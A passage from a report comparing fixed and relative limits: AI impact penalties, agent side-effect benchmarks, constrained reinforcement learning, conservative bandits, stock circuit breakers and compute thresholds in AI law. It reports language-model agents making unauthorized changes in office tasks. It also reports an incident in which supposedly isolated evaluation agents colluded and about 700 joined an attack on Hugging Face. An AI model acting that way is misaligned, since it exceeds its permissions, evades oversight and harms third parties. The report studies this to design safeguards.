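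The version without simulation failed the off-switch test because of a delayed effect. The agent had two steps to disable the switch, so it seemed to lose very little by doing nothing in the first. With a γ of 0.996 and staying on as the only auxiliary goal, the penalty for disabling the switch in the first step is 1 unit. Comparing with actual shutdown would raise the penalty to 250 units.

The table is better evidence about baselines than about the choice between the two measures, because the version of relative reachability in this experiment used the never-acted baseline and counted only losses. Turner and colleagues expect it to pass all five tests if given the same design choices as AUP. They also found that as few as five random goals were enough in the crate test, which supports the idea that the same kinds of damage interfere with most goals.

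### SafeLife

These worlds were tiny, and the agents that simulated the future had perfect models of them. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced harder tests, cautioned that impact measures needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. An agent moves around the grid, earns rewards for creating or removing certain cells, and can disturb a pattern just by coming close to it.

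Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested AUP there with a single auxiliary goal. They trained a neural network to compress each view of the game into one number, and the goal was to make that number high. This version of AUP has no scale term and multiplies the average change in attainable value by λ, so the penalty per unit of change doesn't depend on how much value the agent can already attain. During training, λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

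The task reward ignored patterns of green cells. The side-effect score measured how much these patterns differed at the end from what they would have been without the agent. The table compares AUP with an agent trained by PPO on the task reward alone. The last column describes a simpler penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state.

| Task | AUP's side effects compared with PPO's | AUP's reward compared with PPO's | Starting-state penalty |
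|---|---|---|---|
| Create cells, few green cells | 28% | Higher | Few side effects, but less reward than AUP |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar | Much fewer side effects than AUP, but less reward |
| Create cells, more green cells | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects than AUP, but less reward |
| Create cells while others appear at random | 39% | 111% | Usually no reward at all |

The starting-state penalty worked best at preventing side effects when only the agent changed the surroundings. It failed in the task where new cells appeared by themselves. AUP reduced side effects in all four tasks, though by very different amounts.

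These results depended on the settings. When λ rose to 0.5, the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving. In the small grid worlds, more auxiliary goals had reduced side effects, but in SafeLife four or eight goals worked worse than one, and Turner and colleagues could not say why. They tuned the settings on one task and tested the agents in the same environments used for training. In another experiment, where every episode took place in a new environment, AUP still caused fewer side effects than PPO. Turner and colleagues did not compare the fixed penalty with a scaled one, so the experiments don't show which works better in a large environment.

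### Agents that use email and calendars

The game-playing agents learned a single task by trial and error, and each had a small set of moves that included doing nothing. A language-model agent can write almost any message, and its effects depend on how people respond. Nobody can list all the states an office could reach, so success in SafeLife is weak evidence that an impact penalty would work there. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts AUP to language models by comparing overseers' scores for an action and a cautious default. It drops the scale term because its method adjusts λ during use.

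*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures side effects against what the user permitted instead. Its benchmark, SABENCH, has 201 tasks that involve email, calendars and support tickets. Each task lists the authorized changes, and any other change counts as a side effect, apart from minor bookkeeping. Suppose a user asks an agent to answer a customer's email about an outage, and the company also has an internal ticket about the problem. The agent is authorized to send the reply, so only a comment on the ticket would count as a side effect. Both would count as changes if measured against a world where the agent did nothing.

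Eleven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, each attempted every task once. They made unauthorized changes in 15.2% of runs, and about half of these runs had effects visible outside the company. Among runs that met the user's goal, 12.8% included an unauthorized change. That figure overstates how often an agent did the job and also did something unauthorized, because it includes 45 ambiguous tasks that counted as successful whatever the agent did. In those tasks, the agent should have asked a question before changing anything, for example when two emails matched the user's description. The models went ahead without asking in 38.8% of runs on these tasks. On the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorized change.

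A model's success rate did not predict how often it made unauthorized changes. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 both met the goal in about 88% of runs, but GPT-5.4 made unauthorized changes in 7.5% of runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9%. These changes were about twice as common when the target belonged to a linked structure, such as a recurring meeting, or when related records were spread across several tools.

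A list of permissions is an absolute limit that does not loosen as the agent gains more resources. It also gives the agent no reason to undo authorized work or to stop changes made by others. But somebody has to decide in advance what each request permits, and impact penalties were designed to avoid that kind of work. The benchmark also counts unauthorized changes without measuring their severity, so an unnecessary comment on a ticket counts the same as the cancellation of a series of meetings.

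## Should a working agent's costs be capped at a fixed amount or a percentage?

An agent doing authorized work may still order the wrong part, waste staff time or try a new supplier who delivers late. Its owner can cap such costs at a fixed amount, or can require the agent to earn at least a certain percentage of what the existing way of working would have earned. A fixed amount suits losses that the owner cannot recover, but someone has to revise it when the scale of the work changes. A percentage adjusts automatically, but it allows a very bad spell if enough ordinary days offset it, and it becomes less strict when the existing way of working earns less. American stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices fall too far, switched their limits from fixed amounts to percentages in 1998, after rising share prices had made the fixed amounts far too strict.

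### A fixed cap on average cost

Constrained reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximize its reward while keeping its costs under a separate limit. In the usual version, the expected total cost of a task has to stay within a fixed amount d:

E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T] ≤ d

Here c₁ is the cost of the first step, T is the number of steps, and E is the average over many attempts. Many versions give later costs slightly less weight. The costs can be dollars, collisions or anything else the designer can count. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2023) points out that they may be unrelated to the reward.

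Training often enforces the cap d by subtracting λ times the cost from the reward, much like an impact penalty, but λ changes during training. It rises when the average cost is above d and falls when the average is below d. The designer therefore chooses the cap, and training determines the strength of the penalty.

*Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Cho and colleagues, 2022) tested this approach on a simulated robot that had to reach a series of goals without touching other objects. Each touch added 1 point to the cost, an attempt lasted up to 1,000 steps, and the cap d was 15. A version of PPO with an adjustable λ kept the average cost near 15. But about 35% of attempts still exceeded 15, because a cap on the average allows high-cost attempts as long as low-cost ones balance them.

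The cap also applies only after training. While the robot is learning, it may hit far more than 15 objects per attempt, which matters little in a simulation but a great deal if it learns on the job.

A fixed limit d becomes stricter as the task gets longer. Fifteen contacts in 1,000 steps is a rate of 1.5%. If the task grows to 10,000 steps, the same limit allows a rate of only 0.15%, which the robot may be unable to achieve. If the task shrinks to 100 steps, the robot can touch something in 15% of them. The owner could limit the rate to 1.5% instead, but that would allow 150 contacts in the 10,000-step task. Limiting the rate is better if each contact scratches the paint, while limiting the total is better if the twentieth contact breaks the robot.

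### Limits on bad outcomes

Three agents with similar average losses can carry very different risks.

| Agent | Daily loss | Average loss | Chance of losing more than $500 | Average of the worst 1% of days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $500 every day | $500 | 0% | $500 |
| B | $1,000 on 40 days in 100, otherwise nothing | $400 | 40% | $1,000 |
| C | $50,000 on one day in 100, otherwise nothing | $500 | 1% | $50,000 |

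All three comply with a $500 cap on the average. To exclude agents like B, Jung and colleagues limit the chance that the total cost exceeds d, which engineers call the outage probability:

P(total cost > d) ≤ ε

ε was 10% in some runs and 20% in others. The method stayed close to both targets in all three test environments, but it earned less reward than the method that limited only the average. Both d and ε are absolute limits.

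With ε at 1%, the rule still allows agent C, because it limits how often a loss exceeds $500 but not the size of that loss. A cap on the average loss over the worst 1% of days (conditional value at risk) excludes C as well. This cap is always at least as strict as the corresponding limit on probability, because if the worst 1% of days cost $500 on average, no more than 1% of days can cost over $500.

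This holds only if the agent can estimate its worst days correctly. Jung and colleagues also tested an earlier method that limits conditional value at risk and assumes costs follow a bell curve. It stayed within the permitted probability in the simplest environment but not in the other two, where very high costs were more common than a bell curve predicts.

Focusing on the worst cases can also make an agent too cautious to learn. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) describes a maze with a short path, where a guard occasionally appears and causes a very high cost, and a longer path with a fixed, acceptable cost. An agent that considered only average cost took the short path. A cautious agent should have taken the long path, but it overestimated that path's cost and took neither. McCarthy and colleagues' own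 agent took the long path because they had it assume, while exploring, that uncertain costs would be low.

### A floor set by the existing policy

Many companies already have a way of doing the work and want an agent to improve on it without losing much in the meantime. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a company that wants to test new versions of its website but cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. The paper treats this as a bandit problem, named after slot machines, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among several options. The agent sees only the reward of the option it chose, so it has to try unfamiliar ones to learn about them.

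Let x₁, x₂ and so on be the agent's daily earnings, and b₁, b₂ and so on what the existing policy would have earned. For every day t, the agent has to satisfy

x₁ + … + x_t ≥ (1 − α) · (b₁ + … + b_t)

where α is the fraction the company is willing to lose. This is a relative limit with the existing policy as its baseline. If the existing policy earns 100 a day and α is 0.1, the floor rises by 90 a day. Each day on which the agent follows the existing policy adds 10 to its slack, the amount by which its earnings exceed the floor.

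| What the agent has done | Earned | Floor | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ordinary day | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| 9 ordinary days | 900 | 810 | 90 |
| 9 ordinary days, then 1 day with no earnings | 900 | 900 | 0 |
| 90 ordinary days | 9,000 | 8,100 | 900 |
| 90 ordinary days, then 10 days with no earnings | 9,000 | 9,000 | 0 |

After a year of ordinary days, the agent has 3,650 in slack and could earn nothing for 40 days in a row without breaking the rule. If it finds an option that earns 120 a day, its slack grows by 30 a day, so the rule allows a more successful agent to fail on a larger scale. An owner who hears "at most 10% below normal" may not expect this.

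In Wu and colleagues' method, the agent picks the option that could plausibly be the best and works out the lowest total it could plausibly end up with if it tries that option. If that total is above the floor, the agent tries the option. Otherwise it follows the existing policy for the day and builds up slack. A simpler approach is to build up enough slack at the start to cover everything the agent might lose while learning, but this takes so long that the agent loses far more. Wu and colleagues prove that their method's extra loss is close to the lowest possible. In their bound, the extra loss is inversely proportional to α, the permitted percentage loss, so reducing α from 10% to 5% roughly doubles it.

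Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*, simulated a similar method with 100 options, using the tenth best as the existing policy. Their cautious agent never fell below the floor in the first 1,000 rounds, whichever α they chose. An ordinary learning agent often did, especially when α was small. The cautious agent learned more slowly at first but later performed about as well as the ordinary one.

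These methods compare expected earnings, so bad luck can still push the actual total below the floor. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2020) applies the floor to the money actually received, which is what matters to a start-up with debts to pay. Its agent tries a new option only if its total would stay at or above the floor even if it earned nothing that day. In the example above, it can first do so on day 10, when the 900 it has already earned equals that day's floor. This guarantee is certain, but only if the existing policy's earnings are known or stay within a known range.

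In *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023), the agent cannot save slack from one episode to the next, because each episode, such as one walk by a robot from start to finish, has its own floor. The floor is a fixed amount below what the existing policy is expected to earn, and the agent stays above it by mixing that policy with a new one. If the floor is 90, the existing policy earns 100 and the new one might earn only 40, an agent that chose between them at random could use the new one at most one time in six. The expected reward is then at least 90, but an episode in which the agent uses the new policy may still earn only 40.

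### When the existing policy gets worse

Suppose a competitor opens nearby and the existing policy's earnings fall from 100 to 50 a day. If the baseline falls too, the floor rises by only 45 a day, and the agent complies while earning less than half of what the company used to make. If the owner has fixed the baseline at 100, the floor rises by 90 a day, and even the existing policy falls short by 40 a day. Slack of 900 would cover this shortfall for 22 days, after which the agent might have no way to comply.

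Kazerouni and colleagues allow the existing policy's earnings to vary but assume that they never fall below some positive minimum. As that minimum approaches zero, their bound on the earnings lost to caution grows without limit. An ordinary day adds only α times the existing policy's earnings to the slack, so an agent whose existing policy earns little has almost no slack for experiments.

The agent can also cause the deterioration itself. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that an agent's earlier actions can leave it in a situation where even the existing policy performs badly. A buying agent that has offended the company's main supplier cannot repair the damage by going back to the old way of ordering. If the owner bases the agent's minimum on what the existing policy would earn from now on, the agent's mistake lowers the minimum it must meet. Basing it on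 what the policy would have earned had the agent never started avoids this, but nobody can observe that amount.

### Circuit breakers on the stock market

The best evidence on how fixed and relative limits work over time comes from the stock market, where much of the trading is automated. A circuit breaker halts trading when prices fall too far in one day, but it doesn't cap losses, because prices can keep falling once trading resumes. In the crash of October 1987, the Dow Jones index of leading American shares lost 23%. A government working group then proposed a one-hour halt after a fall of 250 points and a two-hour halt after 400, according to the Chicago Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank. The exchanges adopted circuit breakers in 1988.

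The circuit-breaker thresholds were fixed in points, so they shrank in percentage terms as the Dow rose. By March 1996, they were less than half their original size in percentage terms, the Los Angeles Times (1996) reported. The Los Angeles Times' *SEC Urges Markets to Ease Circuit Breakers* reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the markets, urged exchanges to halt trading only for declines "of historic proportions". The exchanges raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points, but the Dow kept rising and soon made these too small as well.

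| Date | Fall that caused the first halt | Level of the index | Fall in percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 250 points | about 2,100 | 11.9% |
| March 1996 | 250 points | 5,585 | 4.5% |
| October 1997 | 350 points | 7,715 | 4.5% |
| April 1998 | about 900 points | about 9,000 | 10% |
| Since 2013 | Varies with the index | S&P 500 instead of the Dow | 7% |

The breaker halted the market for the first time on 27 October 1997. According to the SEC staff report *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998), the Dow was down 350 points, or 4.54%, at 2:36 p.m., and trading stopped until 3:06 p.m. By 3:30 p.m. the fall had reached 550 points, which closed the market half an hour early. The Dow ended the day down 7.18% and rose 4.71% the next day.

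The staff concluded that the threshold was too low. The Dow had fallen by at least 4.54% on 11 earlier days since 1945, and there was little sign of the shortage of buyers that would have justified a halt. If the exchanges had set the original thresholds as percentages in 1988, the thresholds would have been about 918 and 1,470 points that day. The market fell 554 points, so it would have stayed open.

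In November 1997 the New York Stock Exchange proposed trading-halt thresholds of 10% and 20%, which it would convert into points once a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NYSE Seeks to Raise Threshold for Trade Halts*. SEC testimony from 1998 noted that only two market events since 1915 would have triggered a breaker at those levels. The rules that took effect in April 1998 had three thresholds, which the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Approves New ‘Circuit Breakers’ for Stock Trading* put at about 900, 1,800 and 2,700 points. Converting percentages into points at intervals gives traders a known number, as a fixed limit does, and keeps it roughly in line with the index, as a percentage limit does.

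A percentage can still be the wrong size. In May 2010 prices plunged and recovered within minutes, but the fall was too small to halt the market. According to IEX (2020), an American stock exchange, the consensus afterwards was that a halt would have been better. In 2012 the exchanges agreed on new rules, which took effect in 2013. These lowered the thresholds to falls of 7%, 13% and 20% from the previous day's close, and used the broader S&P 500 index instead of the Dow. A fall of 7% or 13% now stops trading for 15 minutes unless it happens late in the day, and a fall of 20% closes the market until the next day.

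These rules halted trading four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus pandemic spread. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) found that the halts worked as intended and appeared to calm the market, though the exchanges and trading firms that produced it were judging their own system. They also rejected a lower threshold of 5%, citing the earlier experience with thresholds that were too low.

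The percentage thresholds adjusted for the level of prices but not for volatility. In the first three weeks of February 2020, the S&P 500 moved by an average of 0.7% a day, so a 7% fall was ten times the average daily move. In the first week of March the average was 3.3%, so the same fall was only about twice the average. On 16 March the market crossed the threshold one second after opening, before most of the shares in the index had started trading. A threshold based on recent volatility would have halted trading less often that month, but it would also have allowed larger falls as the crisis grew.

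A daily percentage limit also doesn't stop slow declines, because each day's limit is measured from the previous close. If the market fell 6.9% every day, it would lose half its value in ten days without triggering a halt.

### Do traders rush towards a known limit?

Traders who expect a trading halt may rush to sell before it, and their sales may trigger it. Economists call this the magnet effect. It could also affect agents that share a budget, since an agent that knows the money is about to run out has a reason to order early.

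The SEC's staff found mixed evidence of a magnet effect before the first halt in 1997. They thought it more likely in the last 24 minutes of trading, when investors feared that the market would close for the day. Firms that used automated trading models reported that they had not sold more or faster as the market neared a threshold, because their models did not account for possible halts. Unlike those models, a language-model agent may read about its limit in its instructions, so the limit could produce a magnet effect.

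China tried a stock-market circuit breaker with percentage thresholds in January 2016. A 5% fall in the CSI 300 share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The breaker closed the market on 4 January, the first trading day of the year, and again on 7 January. Using percentages had not made the rule workable, and the authorities suspended it on 8 January.

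In both countries, the threshold for a short pause was close to the threshold for closing the market for the day. The gap was 2 percentage points in China and about 2.6 in the United States in 1997. In March 2020, the first two American thresholds were 6 points apart, and reaching the second would have caused only another short pause. The market never reached it. These few cases suggest, but cannot prove, that a rush to sell is more likely when the next limit is close and its consequences are severe.

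Studies of March 2020 disagree. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that prices appeared to fall faster as they neared the threshold, but it also quotes the New York Stock Exchange as saying that the market stabilized near the 7% level on three of the four days. The WFE, an association of stock exchanges, found in detailed trading data that traders tended to hold back just before the halts. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices became more volatile immediately after trading resumed, but the halts helped to stabilize the market overall.

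The studies based on trading data deserve more weight than the shape of the price curve. Trading halts only when prices fall to a threshold, so anyone who looks only at days with halts will see prices heading towards the limit even if the limit had no effect on them.

### Limits for agents at work

An owner can limit an agent's spending per action, per day, per account or for a whole group of agents. A limit per action catches a single large mistake but not many small ones, so the owner also needs to limit the total.

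If a $500 daily limit resets at midnight, an agent can spend $500 just before midnight and another $500 just after. Applying the limit to any 24-hour period prevents this, but the software then has to record the time of each purchase.

The owner also has to decide how much unspent money carries over. If all of a $500 daily allowance does, an agent that has been idle for a year can spend $182,500 in one day. If none does, the agent can't save up for a reasonable order that costs more than $500. A token bucket, a common solution in computer networks, adds to the allowance at a steady rate until it reaches a maximum. With a maximum of $1,500, the agent can combine up to three days' money.

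The same kind of maximum would fix the main weakness of the conservative bandit rule. If the owner caps the slack at 180, the agent can earn nothing for two days in a row but not for 40. The floor is still relative to the existing policy, but the maximum puts an absolute limit on how much the agent can lose in a bad spell.

A percentage cap is especially useful when it applies to the money left. If an agent has $500 and may spend at most 10% of the remainder on each order, its first order can cost $50 and its second $45. The total never reaches $500, however many orders it places. But by the 23rd order the limit is below $5, so the agent may be unable to buy something important later. The software also has to update the balance before it approves the next order, or several agents could each spend 10% of the same money.

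Stopping at the limit can cause harm. The SEC's staff warned that the early close in 1997 could have caused severe losses on derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on share prices. An agent that runs out of budget halfway through moving a company's records could leave them split between two systems. It should therefore set aside enough to finish or undo a task before starting it, as Du and colleagues' agent checks that its budget would cover the worst result before trying something new.

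Mohammadi's simulated purchases showed that a fixed limit on each agent does not limit what a group can do. A percentage limit has the same weakness, since 20 agents that may each spend 5% of the same budget can spend all of it. A shared budget solves the problem only if it covers every agent in the group.

An incident in July 2026 showed that an owner may not know which agents form a group. OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

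If a rule had allowed each agent 100 network requests an hour, those 700 agents could still have made 70,000 requests an hour together. A group limit has to count actions at a point they must all pass through, such as the company's bank account or internet connection, so that it works even when nobody knows which agents are cooperating.

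## Should laws pick out powerful models by a fixed compute figure or by distance from the frontier?

Lawmakers have to specify which models a law covers, preferably before a company has finished training them. Most have set a fixed threshold for training compute. The alternative is a frontier-connected threshold, which covers every model trained with at least a certain fraction, such as a tenth, of the compute used in the largest training run so far.

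As computing power grows, a fixed compute threshold covers more models every year, while one set relative to the frontier covers a small and fairly steady number. Neither accounts for better training methods, which let developers build more capable models with less compute. Anthropic revealed in December 2026 that most of the models it had released that year fell below the threshold in California's law. A threshold set relative to the frontier might have missed them too, so a low fixed threshold, reviewed regularly, is the better first filter.

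### The rules in force

The EU AI Act sets its figure at 10^25 operations. Heim and Koessler (2024) explain in *Training Compute Thresholds* that the Act presumes any general-purpose model above this figure poses systemic risk, roughly a risk of large-scale harm to society. The provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, but it may argue that its model is an exception.

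California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher than the EU's 10^25 operations. According to the California Department of Technology, the law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. Heim and Koessler calculate that one NVIDIA A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At that rate, about 10,000 of these chips would need a year to reach California's threshold, and about 1,000 would need a year to reach the EU's.

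SB 53 adds a revenue threshold to its compute threshold, and both trigger legal duties rather than set caps. According to the National Law Review's *Client Alert* (2026), every developer of a frontier model must publish a transparency report and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in danger. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million, counting their affiliates, must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and, every three months, send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

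The revenue test spares small companies the cost of compliance, but it is unrelated to danger. A start-up with $2 billion from investors and no sales could train a model far above 10^26 and face only the lighter duties. According to a California Assembly analysis (2025), lawmakers raised the revenue figure from $100 million to $500 million after opponents expressed concerns.

New York's RAISE Act also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations and takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has passed a frontier AI law too, which will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*, an overview of the new American requirements. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says all three state laws center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

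### Relative elements behind the fixed figures

The EU AI Act's fixed compute figure is a proxy for a relative test. Under the Act, a model poses systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. As the best models improve, a model must be more capable to meet this definition. The 10^25 figure stays the same until the Commission amends it, which the Act allows as algorithms and hardware improve. The Commission can also designate a model below the figure as posing systemic risk if it finds equivalent capabilities or impact.

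Guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025 use a ratio to determine who is responsible for a modified model. A company that further trains another developer's model generally becomes the provider of a new model if its own training uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. The larger the original, the more a company can train it without taking on the provider's duties. The threshold is 10^25 operations for an original trained with 3 × 10^25, and 2 × 10^26 for one trained with 6 × 10^26. The second threshold is twice the figure that makes a model "frontier" in California.

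To apply this rule, the company has to know how much compute the original took, and developers often keep that secret. If the company can neither find out nor estimate the total, the Commission's guidelines replace the relative limit with an absolute one, which for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

California's law has a relative aim but no formula for reaching it. Each year, starting by 1 January 2027, the Department of Technology must advise the Legislature whether the definition of a frontier model needs to change to stay aimed at the most advanced models in development. The Legislature must pass a new law to change the compute figure. An earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. The Assembly's analysis lists the removal of that power among the changes that narrowed the bill.

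SB 1047, a Californian bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have delegated more to officials. According to AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, a state agency could have set the compute threshold for fine-tuned models from 2027. The bill's dollar amounts would instead have followed inflation by formula.

### How many models will a fixed figure cover?

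*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many released models will pass different compute thresholds by the end of 2028. When it was published in April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had used more than 10^25 operations, and two had used more than 10^26. The last column below gives the range Kumar and Manning considered 90% likely to contain the true number.

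| Threshold | What the forecast counts | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^25 operations | All models by the end of 2028 | 165 | 103–306 |
| More than 10^26 operations | All models by the end of 2028 | 81 | 45–148 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run to date | New models each year, 2025–2028 | 14–16 | 6–35 |

The forecast starts from the compute used for AI worldwide. Past training runs suggested growth of 6.3 times a year, while an analysis of chip supply, chip efficiency and the share of chips used for AI suggested 3.4 times. Kumar and Manning gave the lower estimate three times as much weight, a choice they call subjective, and arrived at about 4.1 times a year. They assumed that 40% of this compute would go to training models for release during 2025 and 2026, and 30% during the following two years, with the rest going to research experiments and running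 models for users.

Next they divided the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 296 models from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, about 90% of it went to models at least a tenth the size of the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, and most of the rest went to models between a hundredth and a tenth of its size.

Kumar and Manning also had to assume what share of a year's training compute the largest run would use. GPT-3 used 46% of the total in 2020, while Minerva, the largest model of 2022, used 15%. They expected more companies to train at the largest scale, which would reduce any one run's share.

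These counts differ from the number of models a law would cover. The EU does not regulate models that companies offer only elsewhere, such as in China, but it may regulate companies that modify existing models, which the forecast leaves out. The data came from Epoch AI, a research organization whose list includes only models notable for their cost, citations or something similar. The list misses some smaller models, which tends to make the median forecasts too low rather than too high.

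### Why one count grows and the other stays level

A simplified version of the forecasting model explains the difference. Assume that models ten times as large receive, as a group, ten times as much compute, which is about the middle of the range Kumar and Manning used. Let M be the compute of the year's largest training run and s its share of all the training compute that year. The number of new models above a fixed figure c is then about

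ln(M/c)/s

and the number within a factor of ten of the largest run is about

ln(10)/s

The second formula does not contain M, so the count stays the same however large training runs become. The table shows the results for s = 15%.

| Largest run compared with the fixed figure | New models above the fixed figure that year | New models within a factor of ten of the largest |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 15 | 15 |
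| 100 times | 31 | 15 |
| 1,000 times | 46 | 15 |

If the largest run grows fourfold every year, the number of models that newly cross the fixed figure rises by about nine each year. Kumar and Manning also found that this yearly number would keep rising. They warn that governments that overlook this growth may have too few staff to enforce their rules, or may regulate more companies than they intended.

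The frontier-connected count stays steady only while s does. If s fell to 5%, which would leave room for as many as 20 runs of the largest size in a year, the threshold would cover about 46 new models instead of 15. If one company used half of all training compute, it would cover about five. The number of models covered therefore depends on how many companies compete at the largest scale, but not on growth in scale itself. That may suit a regulator, because more competitors at the frontier mean more organizations to supervise.

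### Anthropic's disclosure

The first two years of the forecast are hard to check, because laboratories usually treat training compute as a trade secret and outsiders have to estimate it. There is some evidence that these estimates are too high. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December 2026 that outsiders generally overestimate the compute used to train the company's Claude models, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家). He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10^26 operations, some of them far fewer, and that these included models that advanced the frontier of AI capability. He gave no totals for individual models.

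Training Gemini Ultra, the largest model of 2023, took about 5 × 10^25 operations. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models therefore took less than twice as many. If the largest training run had grown fourfold a year, it would have reached about 3.2 × 10^27 operations by 2026. Either Anthropic's models fell far below the trend, or the trend was slower than outsiders believed.

This counts against the forecast for 10^26 but does not refute it. The statement covers only one company, and it leaves open that a few Claude models passed the figure. McCandlish also said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it cannot see their data, so they may well have released many models above 10^26. The disclosure does weaken the assumption that a company at the frontier will keep putting its growing compute into ever larger training runs. It does not contradict the assumed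 growth in total computing power, since Anthropic could have used new chips for experiments and for serving customers.

For lawmakers, the disclosure matters more as evidence of which models the law covers. A model can advance the frontier without meeting California's definition of a "frontier model". McCandlish argued that much of the recent gain in capability had come from better algorithms, and that a threshold of 10^26 operations alone could exclude capable models. He added that regulation did not cover the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 because it relied on this figure.

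Anthropic supported SB 53 and described 10^26 as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended lowering the figure to 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish says this might affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because more Claude models would come under the rules. On Kumar and Manning's median forecast, the lower figure would raise the number of models above the threshold by the end of 2028 from 81 to 165. The revenue test would exempt some of these models from the heavier duties.

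McCandlish's account comes from Anthropic itself, and nobody outside the company can check it without totals for each model. But Anthropic had a commercial reason to keep the information private, so an overstatement is less likely than if disclosure clearly benefited the company.

### When the same capability needs less compute

Suppose it takes 2 × 10^26 operations to build a model that can find security holes in well-protected software. If better methods cut the requirement to a third each year, a developer can build an equally capable and equally dangerous model a year later with 6.7 × 10^25 operations, which is below California's figure. After three years, 7.4 × 10^24 operations are enough, which is below the EU's figure too.

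Heim and Koessler anticipated this problem in 2024 but expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually. They still chose compute because a company can estimate the total before training starts, and an outside party, such as a company that rents out chips, can check it. Capability tests track risk more closely, but nobody can run them before the model exists. Some companies have based triggers on effective compute, which adjusts the number of operations for better methods. It also tracks risk more closely but is harder to measure.

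Work done after the main training run adds to the difficulty. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such work can improve a model's abilities as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. But they recommend counting only the main run, partly because fine-tuning usually added around 1% to the total, and 14% in the largest case they knew of. Those figures predate the large reinforcement learning runs that developers now use to train models to reason. SB 53 includes the developer's later training in the count, but this makes the total harder to establish because a model can cross the threshold months after its release.

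A threshold tied to the frontier does not correct for better methods, because it is based on the largest amount of compute rather than the greatest capability. Suppose one of Anthropic's competitors kept to the fourfold trend and trained a model with 3.2 × 10^27 operations in 2026. A threshold at a tenth of the largest run would then be 3.2 × 10^26, more than three times California's figure, and the Claude models below 10^26 would be even further from being covered. To cover a model trained with 10^26 operations, the threshold would have to be about a thirtieth of the largest run, and the law would then also cover many more models that pose little risk.

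### What a moving line lets through

A threshold tied to the frontier can also exempt a model that is as dangerous as one it used to cover. Suppose the threshold is a tenth of the largest training run so far. If that run used 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold is 5 × 10^25, and a developer training a model with 10^26 operations has to test it for dangerous uses. If the largest run grows fourfold each year, after two years it uses 8 × 10^27 operations and the threshold is 8 × 10^26. Another developer can then train a model with 10^26 operations without having to test it, even though it can do at least as much harm as the first one, and probably more if methods have improved.

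The exemption would make sense if society had become better at coping with such models in the meantime. Heim and Koessler say a threshold should depend partly on society's ability to deal with attacks and failures, and on the number and capacity of malicious users. Software companies might, for instance, use newer models to fix the security flaws that an older one could find. But nothing ensures that defences improve as fast as the largest training run grows, and hospitals that still run old software do not become safer when a laboratory trains a larger model.

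The argument for a threshold that moves with the frontier is that it lets regulators focus their attention and spares companies unnecessary costs. A regulator with enough staff to examine 15 models a year cannot examine 46 as carefully. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) calls for a definition that keeps up with the technology, and warns that an overly broad one subjects relatively benign models to unnecessary regulation. Heim and Koessler also see reasons to raise a threshold over time, since experience may show that models just above it pose little risk, and cheaper computing brings companies with fewer resources into its scope.

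### A baseline that competitors keep secret

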